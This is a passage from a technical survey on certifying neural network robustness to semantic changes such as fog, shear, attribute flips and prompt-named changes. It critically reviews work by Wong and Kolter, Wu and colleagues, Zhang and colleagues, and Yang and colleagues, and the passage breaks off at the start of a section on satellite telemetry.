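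Suppose one pair shows a clear street and the same street in fog. An encoder network receives both pictures and outputs a mean and a spread for each latent variable. The training program draws latent values from these distributions, and the generator rebuilds the foggy picture from the clear one and the drawn values. A third network, the prior network, receives only the clear picture and predicts which latent values are likely. Training reduces both the error in the rebuilt picture and the gap between the encoder's distributions and the prior network's.

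The finished model no longer needs the encoder. For a new photograph x, the prior network supplies a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the region is

$$S(x) = \{\, G(x,\; \mu(x) + z\,\sigma(x)) \;:\; \|z\| \le \delta \,\}$$

The region for a clear photograph is centred on the prior network's average prediction, such as a moderately foggy street, so the photograph itself may lie outside the region.

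Matching pairs are hard to collect, because few people photograph the same street in sunshine and in snow with the same cars parked along it, so researchers often make the second picture with software. They can also train on two unmatched collections, such as one of clear streets and one of snowy streets. The generator is then trained to turn a clear picture into one that a second network can't distinguish from those in the snowy collection. MUNIT, a method of this kind, splits each picture into content and style, and combines the content of one picture with a style from the other collection. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses it on tissue slides, satellite images, and a collection that mixes photographs with paintings, cartoons and sketches.

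A generator trained on unmatched collections can learn the wrong change. If the snowy streets also have more trucks, it may learn to add trucks. Wong and Kolter argue that training on pairs avoids the need to separate such features and allows more targeted and complex changes.

### Curved outputs and false counterexamples

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) showed how to prove the claim for generators of this kind in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*. Co-author Alexander Robey later made the work a chapter of the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*.

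The main difficulty is in the generator's last layer. Most verifiers of the time expected networks built from ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive input unchanged, so a verifier can treat these as two cases and calculate exactly in each. Image generators usually end in a sigmoid, which squeezes any number v into the range from 0 to 1 so that it can serve as a brightness:

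$$\rho(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

The sigmoid's graph is S-shaped and has no straight piece, so splitting it into two cases never makes the calculation exact. The generator has one sigmoid for each number in the picture, or 784 for an MNIST digit and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

If the input to a sigmoid can lie anywhere between −3 and 3, a verifier typically encloses this stretch of the curve between two straight lines. At an input of −1, the generator outputs a brightness of 0.27, but the lines allow anything from 0.27 to 0.39. When the bounds are this loose for hundreds of pixels, the verifier may find a "counterexample" that the generator can't produce. Verifiers that could handle sigmoids had no way to continue after finding one.

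Wu and colleagues check the counterexample against the true curve. If every pixel lies on the curve, the failure is real. If a pixel lies above it, say with a brightness of 0.38 at an input of −1, they add a new upper limit made of two straight segments that meet on the curve at −1. The left segment runs back to the curve at −3, and the right one rises just steeply enough to stay above the curve. This rules out the false counterexample and tightens the limit nearby. At an input of −2, where the true value is 0.12, the upper limit falls from 0.22 to 0.16. The verifier then runs again with the new limits.

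Wu and colleagues prove that two segments are always enough to exclude a false value. They also prove that the new limits never exclude a true one, so a successful proof covers everything the generator can produce. But each bend gives the verifier another pair of cases. Bending the limits for all 784 pixels at once could create 2<sup>784</sup> combinations, so the method adds at most 30 bends in the first round and doubles the allowance in each later round. Most problems needed only a few rounds. Wu and colleagues also tried using detailed limits for every sigmoid from the start, which took much longer.

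To measure the gain, they increased δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed. The table shows the average radius reached over 100 test images, for one pair of networks on each dataset:

| Method | Sheared digits (MNIST) | Fog (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Two fixed lines, no cases | 0.104 | 0.219 |
| Two fixed lines, with cases for the ReLUs | 0.139 | 0.273 |
| Lines refined where too loose | 0.157 | 0.287 |

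Across ten pairs of networks, the refinement extended the radius by only about 5% to 13% compared with the second method. The proofs took 2 to 18 times as long, partly because the regions were larger. The refinement helped more with classifiers that contain sigmoids themselves. On one norm-ball benchmark, it raised the number of images proved robust from 57 to 96 out of 99.

### Ten kinds of change

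Wu and colleagues then trained a generator for each of ten changes and tested classifiers that had received only ordinary training. The table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which they proved the claim within 20 minutes:

| Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST: contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST: blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST: scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
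| MNIST: shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST: rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10: brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10: contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10: fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

They suggest that a developer could use such a table to find which changes a network is especially vulnerable to. But comparing the rows is risky, because each generator has its own scale for δ and the prior network rescales it again for every image. A δ of 0.2 could mean a strong shear in one row and a barely visible change in brightness in another. Generating the images at the edge of each region and measuring their shear in degrees would make the results much easier to interpret. The missing images are not all failures, because the verifier ran out of time on some of them.

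Another experiment compared four ways of training a classifier for sheared digits. The second column below gives its accuracy on pictures from the generator, and the last two give the percentage of images proved robust among the first 500 that it classified correctly:

| Training | Accuracy on generated pictures | Proved, δ = 0.05 | Proved, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
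| Looking for features that work across groups of data | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Against small pixel changes | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| With generated variations | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

The second and third methods have nearly the same accuracy on generated pictures but very different proof rates at δ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that accuracy is a poor substitute for verification. Training with generated variations worked best, though a classifier trained on a generator's pictures has an advantage when tested on similar pictures.

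The figures also vary between experiments. Wu and colleagues name the same generator and classifier designs in both, but the proof rate for the ordinary classifier at δ = 0.1 is 76% (of 100 images) in the first table and 62.4% in the second. The choice of images, the settings or a new training run could explain the difference. Le and Cao's experiment with random seeds, described earlier, suggests that retraining alone can change proof rates by this much.

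### The dist_shift benchmark in 2026

The team behind Marabou, the verifier that Wu and colleagues used, turned the sheared digits into a benchmark for VNN-COMP called dist_shift. Ladner and colleagues report that six tools solved all 72 of its problems in 2026, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples. The six were α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, n2v and CORA. The remaining entrants did less well:

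| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 53 | 8 | 0 |
| NNV | 49 | 8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| ACT | 64 | 1 | 7 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 8 |

ACT proved every true claim but lost points on seven of the eight false ones, which left it with a negative total. SobolBox, which searches by sampling, found every counterexample but proved none of the true claims. The failures in this benchmark are therefore fairly easy to find, and the tools differ mainly in what they can prove.

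The competition's time limit allows five minutes per problem on average, compared with the 20 that Wu and colleagues allowed in 2022. α,β-CROWN can now split curved functions into cases as well, so sigmoids are no longer a serious obstacle for networks of this size. But the images are still small grey digits altered in only one way. The benchmark's description gives no radius, so the 64 proofs out of 72 (89%) don't show how much shear the classifier can withstand.

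### When a latent ball contains the real change

A proof over S(x) covers real fog only if S(x) contains the foggy picture, or something very close to it. Wong and Kolter call this the necessary subset property. For a real pair of pictures, x and its changed version x̃, they search the latent ball for the generated picture nearest to x̃ and measure the remaining error. Their second property, sufficient likelihood, requires random draws from the generator to resemble real changes often enough. The subset property matters more for a worst-case guarantee, and sufficient likelihood matters more for generating training data.

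They prove that good training leads to both. For the first property, let E be an upper limit on the average squared error, added up over all pixels, when the generator rebuilds x̃ from the encoder's latent values. Let r be the radius of a ball that contains a share 1 − α of a standard normal distribution. Then some z satisfies both of these conditions:

$$\|z\| \le Br + \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i K_i} \qquad\qquad \|G(x,\mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x)) - \tilde{x}\|^2 \le \frac{E}{1-\alpha}$$

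Each K<sub>i</sub> limits the gap between the encoder's range and the prior network's for one latent variable, and B depends on these gaps.

The core of the proof is an averaging argument. If every point in a ball with 90% of the probability had an error above E/0.9, the average error would exceed E, so at least one point in the ball must have an error of at most E/0.9. The ball is centred on the encoder's values, so the rest of the proof works out how far one must go from the prior network's centre to reach that point.

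By the theorem, the error approaches E = 0 and the radius approaches r as training becomes perfect. Wong and Kolter note in a footnote that real autoencoders may never reach these limits. In fact, a generator can't reach both limits for two different versions of the same photograph. If the gaps are zero, the latent values carry no information about which version to draw, so the generator can't rebuild both a light fog and a thick one.

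The required radius is large for realistic gaps. Wong and Kolter measured an average gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) of 69.3 on CIFAR-10 photographs with 12 kinds of corruption. The theorem requires the K<sub>i</sub> to add up to at least twice the gap, so for a pair with this gap the radius must exceed √138.6, or about 11.8. For rotated, shifted and skewed digits, the average gap was 22.2, which gives a radius above 6.7. These radii are sufficient under the theorem, but smaller ones may be enough in practice. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, half of the latent encodings lay within 3.9 and a quarter lay beyond 10.2.

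Wu and colleagues cite this theorem in support of their regions, but their largest δ is 0.5. Each of their generators learns a single change, so the distances are not directly comparable. Still, the latent variables are measured in standard deviations, and only 38% of a normal distribution lies within half a standard deviation of the mean. The share with every variable in that range is 15% for two independent latent variables and about one in 2,200 for eight. Most of the shear or fog that the generator learned could therefore lie outside the region in the table.

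The nearest generated picture can also be some distance from the real one. Wong and Kolter measured an average error of 0.005 for the corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.006 for the real changes in lighting. If these are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, they equal about 18 and 20 brightness levels out of 255. A picture with an error of this size may still look convincing, but the error is large for a proof. Ma and colleagues' remedy, a norm ball around every generated picture, would have to allow a maximum pixel change of at least 18/255 to include a typical corrupted photograph. That is more than twice the largest radius in the CIFAR-10 certificates described earlier.

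### A filter for unrealistic counterexamples

A generator can also define the region without starting from a particular photograph. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) placed a generator in front of a clothing classifier so that the search for failures would cover only pictures that look like clothing. Its 20 properties apply to all such pictures. One requires the network to rank "sandal" above "shirt" for sneakers.

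They avoided the problem of curved outputs by replacing the generator's sigmoid with a function that rises in a straight line from 0 at an input of −2 to 1 at an input of 2, and is flat on either side. Most verifiers could then handle the generator, although it had to be tiny, with two latent variables and 24 neurons in its hidden layer. Each latent variable could range over three standard deviations either way, which covers 99.5% of what the generator would draw at random. A ball with a δ of 0.5 covers a far smaller share of what its own generator would draw.

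To judge whether a counterexample looked realistic, they used a second, larger autoencoder with 100 latent variables. It rebuilt each counterexample 100 times, and they averaged the structural similarity between the original and the copies. Realistic images should score higher because an autoencoder trained on clothing rebuilds a shoe better than random speckle. Without the generator, the median score was below 0.1 and most counterexamples looked like noise. With it, the median was above 0.6 and many looked like boots, trousers or sandals. The tools also found fewer counterexamples with the generator. One attack found 56 in 100 runs, compared with 74 without it.

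Toledo and colleagues also report that the tool nnenum produced 25 proofs of properties that no tool could prove for unrestricted inputs. That number must include repeated runs, since they tested only 20 properties, five times each. The proofs apply to a generator that draws rather few kinds of clothing, and they say more work is needed to guarantee that such a generator is faithful.

The same approach also worked for finding counterexamples in a much larger network, DroNet, which steers a drone using 200-by-200-pixel camera images. Without a generator, an attack found counterexamples to all ten properties in every run. It found them for six properties with an autoencoder's generator and for two with a generative adversarial network. The generated counterexamples contained roads, trees and horizons. The smaller numbers could mean that many of the original failures were irrelevant, or that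 the generators produce too few roads to reveal them. The networks were too large for the verifiers, so there is no proof to settle the question.

The similarity score is a useful check because it comes from a separate network, but it measures something narrower than realism. Counterexamples from the clothing generator tended to score higher than the median real test picture. Smooth, typical shapes are probably easiest for an autoencoder to rebuild, so they score higher than real clothes with unusual details. Simpler generators with only one or two latent variables scored slightly better than larger ones but produced less varied pictures. A high score therefore doesn't show that the generator covers the variety in real data. Toledo and colleagues also judged the pictures themselves, and planned to ask other people later.

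### Leaving the generator out of the proof

Most of the computation in these proofs goes into following the latent variables through the generator and the early layers of the classifier. *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) showed how to skip both. The early layers of a classifier turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the later layers use the features to compute a label. Hanspal and Lomuscio attach a small reversible network that turns the features into the same number of latent variables. The verifier runs this network backwards from a set of latent values to a set of features, then follows the features through the later layers only.

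They define three kinds of latent set. A segment is the straight path between two encoded pictures, such as a face and its mirror image. An axis varies only the latent variables trained to follow one change, such as the angle of view or a named attribute. A region is a small box around one encoded picture. The table compares methods on 100 segments between faces and their mirror images, for a network that classifies celebrities as male or female:

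| Method | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Seconds per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof includes a tiny generator | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 |
| Proof includes a deeper generator | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 |
| Proof includes a large generator | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| No generator, 32 latent variables | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| No generator, 392 latent variables | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 |

The new method is clearly faster and works with larger classifiers such as ResNet-18. But the proof rates are hard to compare, because the methods don't examine the same region. Verification with a generator found counterexamples for 29 to 42 of the pairs, while no version of the new method found them for more than 12, so its higher proof rate probably comes partly from an easier region. Boxes were much harder than segments, and fewer than 10% of them passed even when each latent variable could change by at most 0.01.

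The region also depends on the classifier, because the classifier's early layers help define the latent variables. Two classifiers therefore get different tests, and Li and colleagues objected to using a network's decision regions for the same reason. Hanspal and Lomuscio answer that one can treat the early layers as an independent encoder. That is reasonable for testing one finished network, but it doesn't help someone choose between two.

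A set of features may also include values that no picture would produce. Hanspal and Lomuscio test for this by turning each counterexample into a picture with a generator and running the full classifier on it. On the faces, only 34% of the counterexamples were still misclassified, but a short search around each of the others found a real failure. For traffic signs, 85% were still misclassified, and the search raised the share with a real failure to 92%.

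They acknowledge that nothing guarantees that a latent set contains all the intended variations. To check, they take two pictures of an object from widely separated angles, obtain more from the angles in between, and measure how far the encodings of the in-between pictures lie from the straight line connecting the encodings of the first two. Most lay much closer to the line than with an untrained encoder. Because the in-between pictures come from the original data or a 3D modelling program instead of the generator, the check can reveal real variations that the region leaves out. The check is only possible when someone can make these pictures, which is much harder for a storm than for a chair modelled on a computer.

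### What a failed proof can reveal

Wu and colleagues accept that their guarantee is only as good as the generator, but they point out that a failed proof produces a counterexample people can inspect. A plausible sheared 7 that the classifier labels a 1 shows a fault in the classifier, while a smear shows a fault in the generator. The smear's latent values may then indicate a kind of change for which the generator needs more training data. They compare this with industrial verification, where engineers keep revising a specification as they learn more.

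This reply covers pictures that are in the region but shouldn't be. It doesn't help much with pictures that are missing from the region, such as runways with shadows that the generator might never draw, because a successful proof produces no picture to inspect. Wu and colleagues say that a successful proof identifies a large class of inputs on which the classifier is robust. That is true, but the class may leave out the weather that prompted the work.

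They check the generators mainly with sample pictures from evenly spaced latent values, which can show that a change looks right but not that the region is complete. In future, they want people to review both the samples and the counterexamples. Software produced all ten of their "real-world" changes, so they could easily have run a stronger test by applying that software to test images and searching each latent ball for the generated picture nearest to the changed image, as Wong and Kolter do. A failed search for thick fog, for example, would show directly that the region lacks it.

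Tests on classifiers give mixed evidence on how much a generator's errors matter. Wong and Kolter trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted by software and another on random pictures from their generator. The classifier trained on the generator's pictures was correct on 90.5% of test photographs corrupted by the software, compared with 87.7% for the other. It also did better on three kinds of corruption that neither classifier was trained on, scoring 89.6% compared with 85.0%.

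The order was reversed on the photographs of real scenes, where the task was to label the materials in each picture. A network trained on the real lighting variations scored 45.2% on new scenes, and one trained on random pictures from the generator scored 41.5%. A third network, trained against the generator's worst cases, scored only 41.7%. It did best when an attacker searched the generator's largest latent ball, scoring 35.4% against 27.1% for the network trained on real photographs. Some of that reversal is expected, because resisting an attacker differs from handling ordinary lighting. But a developer who tested only on the generator's pictures would choose the network that did worse on the real ones.

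## Birds and named attributes: when the region changes the verdict

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, looked for reversals like the one in Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment. They compared two classifiers on pictures from the same generator, using two input regions.

One is a standard classifier, which goes straight from picture to label. The other is a concept bottleneck model, which first scores named attributes, such as wing colour, and then computes the label from those scores, so a person can see which attributes led to the answer. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether this design improves robustness. Rasheed and colleagues found that it made networks harder to attack, while Sinha and colleagues found that small changes easily disturbed the attribute scores. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the two groups had measured different things.

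### One generator, two regions

Both classifiers use ResNet-50, a common image network, with the same pretrained weights. Zhang and colleagues used two collections of photographs for training. CUB-200-2011 has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, and RIVAL-10 has about 26,000 in ten broad classes such as cats and trucks. A generator produced every test picture.

This generator turns its latent variables into a list of attributes, 15 for the birds and 18 for RIVAL-10, and then produces the image from that list. It stores each attribute as a pair of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent". Swapping the two numbers flips the attribute, so a bird with a black wing should become the same bird with a wing that isn't black.

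The first region contains every picture generated from a latent value within a distance ε of the original picture's latent value. The second contains the pictures that result from flipping up to τ attributes. Unlike the latent sets of Hanspal and Lomuscio, neither region depends on the classifier, so both networks get the same test.

The table shows how often random changes of each kind altered the label, in percent:

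| Change | Birds: standard | Birds: attributes | RIVAL-10: standard | RIVAL-10: attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent shift, ε = 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent shift, ε = 0.1 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent shift, ε = 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent shift, ε = 0.8 | 92.6 | 93.2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 attribute flipped | 42.7 | 45.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 attributes flipped | 77.7 | 80.1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
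| 10 attributes flipped | 90.0 | 90.4 | 6.22 | 6.13 |

On the birds, the attribute network changed its label slightly more often in every row. But Zhang and colleagues made nine such comparisons, and nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive. They therefore used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. After the correction, only the difference at five flips remained statistically significant.

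The test overstates the certainty of even that difference. Its five measurements used subsets of 200 pictures each, drawn from the same pool and allowed to overlap, so they vary less than measurements from five fresh samples would. The paper mentions pools of both 1,000 and 400 pictures. The true standard error would be about 1.5 times the one in the test with the larger pool and about 2.4 times with the smaller.

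### Certificates from a vote

Random changes can miss rare failures, so Zhang and colleagues also used randomised smoothing, a way to get a guarantee from a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight version of this guarantee. The method adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the winning label has probability p<sub>A</sub> and the runner-up has p<sub>B</sub>, then no change shorter than R can alter the result of the vote:

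$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.10, "cardinal" gets 80% of the votes, and "tanager" gets 10%. Then R is 0.05 × (0.84 + 1.28), or about 0.106.

The proof treats the network as a black box, so it works for networks far too large for most verifiers. Cohen and colleagues added the noise to pixels and reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for changes up to a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues add it to the latent variables instead. They estimate both probabilities from 1,000 votes and use cautious bounds on them. This gives a worst-case guarantee over the latent ball with 95% confidence, but the guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not to the underlying network.

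The table gives their results for the birds. A vote counts as correct if it matches the original label, and the radius is an average over the correct pictures only:

| σ | Correct: standard | Correct: attributes | Radius: standard | Radius: attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.103 | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.126 | 0.118 |

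When Zhang and colleagues compared the networks on repeated subsets, the standard network's larger radius remained significant after correction at the three lower noise levels but not at 0.30. None of the differences in accuracy remained significant. On RIVAL-10, nearly every vote was unanimous for both networks. With 1,000 votes and σ at 0.10, the largest radius the method can certify is about 0.251, and both networks reached it, so the test could not distinguish them.

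These radii are much smaller than they look beside the latent shifts in the first table. In another experiment, Gaussian noise with σ at 0.05 and 0.10 changed the standard network's label in 24.0% and 39.2% of cases, close to the 27.1% and 42.2% for shifts of 0.05 and 0.1. The shift sizes therefore very probably refer to the noise in each latent variable, not its total length. With 512 latent variables, the usual number for a generator of this type, noise of 0.1 in each has a total length of about 2.3, while the certificates cover a length of about 0.1.

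### Counting flips

For the second region, each vote uses a picture in which every attribute has flipped with probability ρ. The certificate is the number of further flips that cannot change the result.

Suppose ρ is 10% and an attacker flips the wing colour. Of 1,000 votes on the original picture, about 100 came from pictures with the other wing colour. Suppose 56 of those 100 votes were for labels other than the winner, and the winner got all the remaining votes. After the flip, about 900 of 1,000 votes would come from pictures with the other wing colour, so the other labels would get about 504 votes and could win. A certificate for one flip therefore requires the winner to have more than about 94.4% of the original votes, before any allowance for sampling error.

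Hardly any bird pictures meet this requirement. In a version of the test with ten attributes, Zhang and colleagues could certify the standard network against one flip on at most 1.75% of the pictures, whatever the noise level. With the full list of 15, the average certified number of flips was close to zero for both networks. A separate test flipped a fixed number of attributes per vote. With one flip, the standard network's certificate was 0.17 flips larger than the other network's, and this difference held after correction. With two or four flips, there was no reliable difference.

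Voting seems roundabout for a region this small. A list of 15 attributes has only 15 single flips and 32,768 combinations in total. Classifying the 15 pictures that each have one attribute flipped would show exactly whether any single flip changes the original network's verdict, without votes or confidence bounds. Even testing every combination for 200 pictures would take only about 6.6 million classifications.

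### Where the ranking reverses

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the bird pictures with a standard search method that follows the network's gradients to find the most damaging change. The attack either shifted the latent variables or adjusted the numbers in the generator's attribute list. With budgets of 0.01 and 0.03, it presumably made small adjustments to the attribute numbers instead of flipping them, so it covers a third region. The table shows the share of labels that survived:

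| Attack | Standard | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent variables, 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent variables, 0.03 | 8.0% | 23.5% |
| Attribute list, 0.01 | 72.0% | 60.5% |
| Attribute list, 0.03 | 44.0% | 41.0% |

Here the ranking does reverse, because the attribute network is more robust when the attacker controls the latent variables and the standard network is more robust when the attacker controls the attributes. If each figure comes from 200 pictures, as the half-point values suggest, the differences of 15.5 and 11.5 points are roughly 4.4 and 2.5 standard errors. The difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance.

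No other test on the birds reverses the verdict between regions. Under random changes, the standard network is slightly ahead in both regions, though mostly by too little to be reliable. It also has the larger certified radius in the latent region. The verdict for latent changes therefore depends on whether the changes are random or chosen by an attacker. However, a failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, and the attribute network's gradients may be harder for an attack to follow.

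Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that a bottleneck filters out irrelevant variation but also gives attackers a new way to attack. The second claim doesn't fit the experiment very well, because the attacker changes the generator's attribute list and never touches the classifier's own scores, so both networks receive only a picture. A simpler explanation is that the attribute network relies more heavily on the features this attack alters.

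The choice of classes can also reverse the ranking. Because RIVAL-10 was too easy, Zhang and colleagues added ten classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ones:

| Classes added | Labels changed, latent shift of 0.5: standard | Attributes | Certified flips, ρ = 0.10: standard | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten similar | 9.9% | 7.4% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Ten dissimilar | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

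The attribute network is ahead when the classes are similar and behind when they are not. But its advantage in certified flips disappears when ρ rises from 0.10 to 0.20, where similar classes give 2.58 and 2.60. The first two columns also have standard errors of about one point for similar classes, so that difference is suggestive at best.

Lengthening the attribute list also changed the results. Ten random flips altered the standard network's label in 5.8% of cases with 18 attributes, 9.4% with 27 and 2.7% with 36. The attribute network was very slightly better with 27 and slightly worse with 36. Ten is more than half of the attributes in the shortest list but less than a third of those in the longest, so allowing ten flips defines a different region for each list.

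### Only the pictures on which both networks agree

Zhang and colleagues kept only the generated pictures to which both networks gave the same label, and used that label as the correct answer. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, because both networks start at 100% accuracy. But if the shared label is wrong, a network that switches to the right label after a change counts as failing.

The filter also narrows the claim to pictures on which the networks agree. If they agree on 600 of 1,000 generated pictures, a flip rate of 42% applies only to those 600. Many of the other 400 probably lie close to a decision border, so the figures very likely make both networks look more robust than they are on all the generated pictures. The filter could also favour either network. Replacing one network changes the test set for the other, so Zhang and colleagues had to select a new set when they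 compared the standard network with PixPNet, which recognises objects by their typical parts.

A more basic problem with the attribute flips is that they may turn one species into another, in which case a good classifier should change its answer. Bird species often differ in only a few attributes, and a red-winged blackbird without the red on its wing looks much like several other blackbirds. The 42.7% for one flip therefore mixes failures with correct responses, and a lower figure could even mean that a network ignores features that matter, as the certified digit classifier did. Showing people a few hundred of the changed pictures would help separate the failures from the correct responses. The problem is probably much smaller for RIVAL-10, since changing one attribute of a truck does not usually change its class.

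### Changes named in a prompt

Flipping an attribute requires a generator trained to represent it. In *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by naming the change in a text prompt. They generate no images for the proof, and unlike the models of natural variation described earlier, their method needs no example images of the change.

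A vision-language model converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and is trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with the embedding of a prompt for each label, such as "a photo of a gyoza", and picks the label whose prompt is most similar.

The prompts "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza" together define a plane in the space of embeddings. Yang and colleagues split the photograph's embedding into a part in this plane, of length r, and a remainder z<sub>⊥</sub>. They then rotate the first part towards the second prompt and leave the remainder alone:

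$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\, e_1 + \sin\varphi\, e_2) + z_\perp$$

Here e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub> are perpendicular directions in the plane, and the angle φ measures how far the change has gone. One label's lead over another then always has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, so algebra gives the exact angles at which the label can change. Suppose the lead of "gyoza" over "samosa" is 0.03 cos φ − 0.04 sin φ + 0.01. It starts at 0.04 and reaches zero at 48.4 degrees. If the full change takes 60 degrees, the label stays the same for the first 81% of it.

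In one example, a photograph of gyoza keeps its label for the first 77% of the change to "triangular", after which the label becomes "samosa". For "soft", the label changes to "dumplings" after 63%, and for "on a plate", it stays "gyoza" throughout. These are worst-case guarantees, but each covers only a single path of embeddings, and there may be no picture that produces the embeddings along it.

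### Whether the change means what the prompt says

To check the paths, Yang and colleagues collected sequences of pictures that gradually show the named change. Image-generating models made some of the sequences, and others consisted of real photographs. For each sequence, they fitted a curve through the embeddings and measured how much of it kept the original label. The table shows the average difference from this share, in percentage points, for three kinds of path. The first blends the first and last pictures pixel by pixel (a method called ExactLine), the second uses only the prompts, and the third uses the prompts but takes its end point from the last picture:

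| Pictures and change | Pixel blending | Prompts only | Prompts and last picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, colour (generated) | 12.6 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Pets, background (generated) | 10.2 | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Pets, texture (generated) | 18.1 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Cars, colour (real) | 32.8 | 11.3 | 6.2 |
| Surface textures, colour (real) | 29.9 | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| Everyday objects, style (real) | 10.5 | 11.9 | 7.8 |
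| Aircraft, background (real) | 13.0 | 14.9 | 11.0 |
| Aircraft, viewpoint (real) | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 |

The prompts usually predict label changes better than pixel blending, but an average error of 27 points for the aircraft viewpoints is too large to be useful. The third method has an advantage because it takes its end point from the sequence used to judge it. Yang and colleagues also report several errors of exactly zero, but acknowledge that a zero can occur when the label never changes along the reference sequence, which gives little evidence about where a change would occur.

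They also tested how wording affects a prompt's embedding. Replacing an attribute with a synonym barely moved the embedding, while replacing a common name with a scientific one sometimes moved it further. In another test, they ranked prompts with different attribute words by similarity to one another and by similarity to a photograph. In every group, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly for some photographs but not all.

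Most of these checks rely on CLIP itself. It supplied the embeddings for the reference curves and ranked the real photographs, although Yang and colleagues picked the final sequences by hand. If CLIP confuses "triangular" with "fried", the path and the reference could contain the same error. Asking people to order the photographs without CLIP's ranking would be a more independent test.

Yang and colleagues allow for a mismatch between words and pictures by placing a ball of radius δ around every point on the path. The label is safe wherever its lead over each rival exceeds δ times the distance between the two labels' embeddings. In their tests, random changes within the ball almost never altered a label that met this condition. The proof predicts this result, so the tests confirm the calculation but don't show how large δ should be.

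Realistic values of δ may be too large for the method. Yang and colleagues assume that δ is at least the distance between a picture and a matching text. In CLIP, a photograph and its caption often have a similarity of only about 0.3, which is a distance of 1.18. No label can meet the condition once δ reaches 1. Measuring δ between pictures would give a smaller value, but the end of the "triangular" path is still 0.4 away from the nearest real photograph, a samosa with a similarity of 0.92. Yang and colleagues accept that the bound can become too conservative, and warn against treating their certificates as guarantees for safety-critical use.

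They suggest using the certificates to compare vision-language models. But each model has its own embeddings, so the same prompt produces a different path in each. A model could keep its label for the whole path because it recognises gyoza of any shape, or because the word "triangular" hardly changes its embeddings. Running the models on the same sequence of pictures would help tell these cases apart.

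## Sensor readings: spacecraft telemetry, emergency braking and a drone

A person can see whether a generated picture shows a dumpling or a smear, but a column of friction readings from a satellite is much harder to judge, because a real recording and an impossible one can look equally jagged. Researchers who make robustness claims about signals therefore have to define meaningful inputs by other means, such as the physics of the machine, a sensor's data sheet or a simulator.

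### From friction readings to a histogram

Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, studied software that monitors a satellite's reaction wheels. A reaction wheel is a disc driven by an electric motor. When the motor speeds up the disc in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. The wheels spin almost constantly, which wears their bearings, and a failed wheel can end a mission. The software checks for four kinds of anomaly, labelled A, B, C and D for confidentiality, at three levels of urgency.

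It receives the wheel's speed ω and the friction torque f at each time step k, and uses a simple model of how they are related:

$$f_k = f^{d}_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\omega_k) + f^{v}\,\omega_k + \nu_k$$

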